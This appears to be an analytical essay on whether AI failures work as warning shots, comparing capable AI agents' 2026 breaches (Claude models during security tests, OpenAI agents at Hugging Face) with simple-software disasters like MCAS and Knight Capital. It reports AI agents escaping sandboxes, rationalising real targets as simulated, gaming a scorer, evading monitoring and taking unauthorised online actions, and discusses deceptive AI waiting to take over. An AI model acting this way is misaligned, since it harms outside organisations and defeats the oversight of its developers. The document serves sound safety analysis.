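OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to use invented targets, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in setting up another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.

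Three models were involved, and they behaved differently when they met evidence that the targets were real. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar draws on the company's own account of one of them, Mythos 5. According to that account, the model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated. The letter also says that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months.

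These breaches involved both a simple fault and a capable system. The faulty setup gave the models a connection nobody had meant to grant, but a program that could not attack computers would not have caused a breach with it. Such problems are also harder to catch in advance when a system reasons about its situation. Anthropic says its audits before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

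In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions online. A faulty setup can't explain this case, but the power people gave the model still could. In all of these tests, people had also switched off the model's usual protections against cyberattacks.

### Great skill and little known damage

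The 2026 breaches required far more skill than anything the failed programs in earlier cases could do, yet their known damage was much smaller:

| Failure | Could it steer? | Known harm | When people stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order program | No | Over $460 million lost | After about 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike's faulty file | No | Estimated losses of $5.4 billion at large US companies | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days |
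| MCAS | No | 346 deaths | Only after a second crash, over four months after the first |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Stolen credentials, data and code, and the cost of repairs | Two days after they first ran commands there |

High capability doesn't guarantee great harm, but the table can't show that weak systems are more dangerous on average. It includes only one capable system, and the simple faults are there because they did so much damage, unlike thousands of others that did very little.

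The costs are also hard to compare. The CrowdStrike estimate is a modeled figure for business lost across hundreds of companies, while accounts of the Hugging Face attack list the machines and data affected. Staff time, investigations and later misuse of stolen information could add to the cost of the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the extent of the security compromise, so their report is not enough to compare the costs.

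The low damage is also weak evidence of how much harm the agents could have done. They had enough access to do much more, and their narrow aim seems to have protected Hugging Face more than any limit on their ability did. They were trying to get information about a scorer, and deleting Hugging Face's data would not have provided it. Agents with the same skill and a different aim might have had a reason to delete the data.

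The comparison supports the weaker claim more strongly once access is considered. Knight's program could lose a fortune because Knight had connected it to the market. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use Hugging Face's servers, and a weak program in the same sandbox would almost certainly have stayed inside it. A strong system can gain access beyond what people give it, so a list of what they have connected it to is a much less reliable guide to the worst it can do than the same list would be for a weak system.

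Greater capability also doesn't prevent the kinds of accidents that less capable systems cause. The clearest outage that OpenAI's agents caused was on 4 July, when they sent the internal service so much traffic that it stopped working, much as Slammer had overwhelmed networks in 2003. OpenAI's article on long-horizon models describes another case, in which a model struggling with stuck processes issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command happened to time out before it ran.

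### Why harm can rise with capability anyway

If stronger AI systems have worse failures over the next few years, that alone won't show that capability had been limiting the harm. People also give stronger systems more access, which could account for some or all of the increase. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor changes along with the supposed cause and affects the outcome.

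An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A failure costs $100 in a minor job and $10,000 in a high-stakes one, whichever system does it. The strong system fails half as often as the weak one, so people trust it with many more of the high-stakes jobs.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of uses in high-stakes jobs | 1% | 20% |
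| Average cost of a failure | $199 | $2,080 |
| Total cost per 1,000 uses | $199 | $1,040 |

In a job of either kind, the strong system does half as much harm as the weak one, but it does about five times as much overall. Its failures are also ten times as harmful on average. All of the increase comes from *delegation*, people's decisions about which jobs to give each system. Capability has no direct effect on how much harm any failure does, although the averages could suggest that it does.

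To separate the effects of capability and access, researchers have to compare systems with the same access. Kaya and colleagues' study of database agents did this on a small scale. Company records of AI incidents would be more useful if they listed what the system could access, as well as which system it was and what the incident cost.

Delegation and steering can also work together. OpenAI expects that as models take on longer and more complex tasks, the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences. A longer task gives a model more responsibility and more chances to find a way around an obstacle. The Hugging Face agents are an example of both. OpenAI gave them large amounts of computing power and relaxed their safeguards because it thought they might be capable enough to be dangerous and wanted to find out.

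Evidence suggests that delegation lags well behind capability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. They expect safety concerns and regulation, such as US supervision of medical devices, to keep adoption slow wherever errors could do serious harm. The survey predates most AI agents, so the share of work may be much higher now. Their argument also applies best to fields that already have a strong regulator, whereas no regulator had to approve Grigorev's decision to let a coding agent manage his database.

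Delegation is easier to reverse than an advance in capability. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that handing over decisions does not by itself cause a gradual loss of human control, as long as people keep the authority and the practical means to take those decisions back. In the example above, cutting the strong system's share of high-stakes jobs from 20% to 3% would bring its total harm down to that of the weak system, even though it would still do three times as many of those jobs.

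## Whether large harms from weak systems work as warnings

Step-by-step release is supposed to be a safe way to learn, so its failures have to teach something as well as be survivable. A failure can serve as a warning shot, and make people act against a larger danger, only if four conditions hold:

1. People notice the harm.
2. They find its cause.
3. The cause bears on stronger systems.
4. Somebody acts on the lesson.

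If each condition had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all four would hold only 24% of the time.

Failures of simple software have often met every condition except the third. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, investigators explained what MCAS had done, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. These lessons were useful, but people can learn little from them about what a much more capable AI might try to do.

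### How much a failure reveals about stronger systems

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that strong AI systems will be dangerous because of what they aim at, and let $E$ be some failure. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times as likely the failure is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If someone is 20% confident in $D$, their odds are 0.25. A failure that is 1.2 times as likely if $D$ is true raises the odds to 0.3, or 23% confidence. A failure that is five times as likely raises them to 1.25, or 56% confidence.

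The amount of harm an incident causes is not part of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the incident is if future AI systems have dangerous aims with how probable it is if they don't. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers because of an ordinary coding error. Programmers will make such errors in either case, so the ratio is close to 1. It would have been the same if the file had crashed one computer in a laboratory.

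Nine independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.2, would together be as informative as one with a ratio of five. But nine faulty updates aren't independent. Anyone who has seen a few already expects more, so the ninth adds almost no information.

A crude fault can be much better evidence about how people will handle strong systems than about what those systems will aim to do. Knight Capital's unlinked trading limit and PocketOS's unrestricted token are both more likely if organisations are careless in general. Such cases could make someone much more confident that organisations will give strong systems dangerous access without checking what it allows, while leaving their opinion of the systems' aims unchanged.

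Some failures of weak AI systems can also be evidence about what stronger ones might aim for, because developers train both in similar ways. OpenAI thinks that rewarding GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings helped make it sycophantic. A stronger model trained on the same signal might also learn to please people, and be better at hiding it.

### Whether deceptive systems would give any warning

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether any failure will reveal the danger before a catastrophe. One argument for pessimism is that an AI must be fairly clever to do frightening damage, but a slightly cleverer one would succeed if it tried to take over. Few systems would fall between these two levels, and those that did might realise they were not yet capable enough to succeed and wait.

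The first part of this argument resembles the claim that a system's capability limits the harm it can cause. MCAS, a simple piece of ordinary software, is evidence against that claim because it killed 346 people. But the pessimists mostly mean damage that would reveal an AI's bad aims, and MCAS is weak evidence against them because it had no aims.

Optimists reply that there is a wide range of ability between being able to commit a serious crime and being able to seize control of a country. Most humans fall within it. An AI of similar ability might embezzle from its employer or threaten a user, and get caught. Even so, if developers remove each kind of misbehaviour as they catch it, they might be left with only the kinds in which the AI waits and stays hidden.

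The dispute is partly about what counts as a warning shot. A strict definition requires the event to change the minds of most sceptics, and by that standard COVID-19 might not qualify as a warning about worse pandemics. A looser definition includes any obvious harm from a deceptive model in public use, though some researchers doubt that deception will produce even this kind of warning shot.

By 2026 there was a stronger case for expecting warnings. Developers replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might act early, before retraining could change those aims. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, so they might misjudge their chances of success. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, because the agents found previously unknown flaws in another company's systems but did so to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scorer never made.

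This disagreement affects how reassuring a quiet period is. The table starts from the same 20% confidence in $D$ and compares two kinds of failure that might have shown up by now.

| Kind of failure | Chance if $D$ is true | Chance if $D$ is false | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely informative | 12% | 10% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Revealing | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |

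If no system has given itself away as dangerous, that should reassure someone who thinks dangerous systems would often do so, but it should hardly reassure someone who expects them to hide.

### Near misses that people read as successes

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, he argues that people who ask to see one before they worry are asking for an event that will convince them, without saying what it would look like. He says early attempts at deception or manipulation will probably look clumsy, and people will treat them as bugs to patch. His main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because they knew Sydney couldn't carry them out.

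His criticism applies to the definition used here, because nobody can call an event a warning shot until people have acted on it. The four conditions partly avoid the problem, since an observer can check the first three without waiting for a reaction. Governments and developers could also write down in advance which events would make them stop, which would make it harder for them to explain one away later. But a published list might tempt campaigners to stage or exaggerate such events, and false alarms would make people less willing to listen to later warnings.

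Branwen also points out that people can take a near miss as proof of safety. Some people conclude that the danger of nuclear war was never great because none of the many false alarms about nuclear attack led to one. Engineers call a related habit the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a fault because it has done no harm so far.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, tested how people judge near misses. In one experiment, they asked business students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess a fictional manager who, under time pressure, launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused trouble and that the craft kept working only because of where the Sun happened to be. A third group read that the Sun was in a different position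 and the craft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions. Participants rated them about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission.

In related experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't, even when both groups had the same risk figures. Later work with Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster they had avoided, and more cautious when it included clear signs of how close the disaster had come. Most of these decisions were hypothetical, so they are only a rough guide to what a company with money at stake would do.

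It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss if a backup system prevented the disaster, because that is evidence that the backup works. But the Sun's position was luck, and it would not have protected the next mission. Similar luck partly protected Hugging Face, since the agents happened to have nothing to gain from destroying its data.

### Whether a disaster would produce the right response

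Some people who want to halt the development of superhuman AI think it would be a mistake to wait for a warning, because even a terrible one might not help. If a terrorist used AI to create a virus, investigators might never find out where it came from, just as they still disagree about how COVID-19 began. If they did find out, governments might respond by buying more AI to detect outbreaks. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments might buy more AI to defend it. If attacks grew worse slowly, they might never cause alarm, because people would get used to each new level.

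The reaction to the Hugging Face incident supports part of this. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia and dozens of other companies had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of the same companies had just urged the US government not to ban openly released models. They had a serious argument, since safety filters on leading American models had hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack and led it to use a Chinese model instead (Straight Arrow, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Others feared that open models would soon be as capable as the ones that had carried out the attack, and that anyone could remove their safeguards. People on both sides cited the incident, so the fourth condition can hold without producing the response that worried observers want.

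### Market rules after the Flash Crash

The 2010 Flash Crash nearly met all four conditions, if stronger trading programs stand in for stronger AI. Everyone saw prices collapse. About five weeks later, before regulators had published their account of the cause, the SEC approved new trading halts for individual shares. It could act before then because a halt would help no matter which program had started the fall. That November, it also required brokers with direct access to the market to put automatic limits on their orders.

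The new rule did not prevent Knight Capital's losses two years later, because the limit Knight had set could not block orders. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Regulators had also struggled to reconstruct the crash from scattered records, so in 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single record of trading. Brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020. Even when a warning leads to sensible rules, putting them into practice may take years.

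### Confusion over the November 2026 outages

Almost everyone in the United States noticed the outages of November 2026, but the causes were harder to find. Four days after the FAA stopped flights, Transportation Secretary Duffy told reporters that the root cause was still unclear. The software executive T.J. Marlin complained to the Los Angeles Times that official explanations had by then moved from a copper wire to a vendor, an overloaded network and a router. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how organisations that didn't know the cause could be sure it wasn't a cyberattack. They could rule out an attack before finding the cause if they had checked for signs of intrusion, but few published enough for outsiders to judge.

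People also disagreed about whether the failures shared a cause. Marlin called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) reports that Downdetector's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and said outages were trending down. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by AI researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found no comparable run of outages since August 2013.

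Such a run is rare, but it could happen by chance. Downdetector typically records about five major outages in 30 days, or 1.17 a week. If outages occur independently at that rate, a week has six or more about 0.13% of the time, or roughly once in 15 years, which is close to Krishnan's 13 years. The estimate is rough, because Downdetector and the news reports don't count the same events and a small change in the rate changes the result a lot. The dates chosen also affect how unusual the run looks. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) starts its list with a Google Cloud failure in London on 20 October and counts four major incidents in four weeks, which would not be unusual.

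People can't tell what the outages imply about stronger AI until they know what caused them. If the cause was rushed patches for flaws that AI had found, the outages are evidence that institutions struggle to keep up with capable systems. If the causes were a badly installed router and an unrelated server defect, the outages are again almost no evidence about stronger AI.

Rice reports in *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages* that Duffy blamed old hardware and asked Congress for $50.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. Newer equipment might well have handled the flood of messages, but it would not stop a technician from forcing through a bad installation, which was part of the FAA's own explanation. Erin Applebaum, a lawyer who represents airline passengers, told Rice that Congress or an independent expert should oversee the investigation because organisations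 that investigate themselves tend to cut corners.

### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

In its post of 26 August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world". It described the incident as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. OpenAI had paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require automatic monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning during any training or test that involved tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

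These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

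On 22 October, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

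The public learns of most such incidents only if companies disclose them. In September OpenAI published a disclosure framework, in which it promised to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The law may require less. European reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

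Governments have moved more slowly. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

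### A warning or a foreseeable accident

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers call the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) as blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, had objected in July that switching off safeguards "is a human decision", according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026).

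Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had told executives they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. If the report is right, OpenAI could have learned the lesson before any outsider was hurt, and the fourth condition failed.

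A failure that some people could foresee can still be a useful warning to others. If a failure is five times as likely in a world where strong systems would be dangerous as in one where they wouldn't, it would move someone who was 90% confident of the danger only to 98%, but someone at 20% to 56%. If California is right about what OpenAI knew, the company had less to learn from the attack than everyone else did.

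The dispute over blame is also about the third condition. If the attack happened only because OpenAI removed its safeguards, it is mainly a lesson about running tests, much as Knight's losses were a lesson about installing software. OpenAI's own experiments give this reading some support. When it ran the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

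OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment, meaning the model's aims and conduct, as much as of security. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and passed information to one another without permission. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. Developers are likely to train stronger models by similar methods, so the same tendencies could appear again. A hundredfold reduction in incidents per task is less reassuring for a widely used product, because a hundred times as many tasks would produce as many incidents as before.

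### Whether small harm from a capable system teaches more

The Hugging Face incident did far less known damage than MCAS or CrowdStrike's file, but it is better evidence about what stronger AI systems may do, because the agents left a written record of their reasoning that investigators could read. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents saw the same message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. A crash report on a simple program could not contain this kind of evidence, because the program has no reasons to record. Written reasoning may not always reflect what a model is doing, but here it matched the agents' actions closely enough to be useful.

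Such an incident also lets researchers ask new questions. OpenAI could repeat the test with different instructions and measure the change. Engineers can rerun a simple fault too, but they learn only how to repair that program.

As a warning, a large harm has the advantage of being harder to ignore. Two crashes kept the 737 MAX out of US service for 20 months, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Commercial pressure may explain some of the difference, but it was present in both cases. Even a large harm doesn't guarantee a prompt response, since the first crash killed 189 people and did not ground the plane.

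This makes it harder to learn safely from early systems. The failures that reveal most about strong systems come from systems that can steer towards a goal, work around obstacles and cooperate, and those systems are no longer weak enough to be safe. Developers can try to get the same information from deliberate tests instead of public releases, as OpenAI did when it set agents to attack its own defences. This is probably the safest way to learn if the tests stay contained, but the attack on Hugging Face began as a test of this kind.
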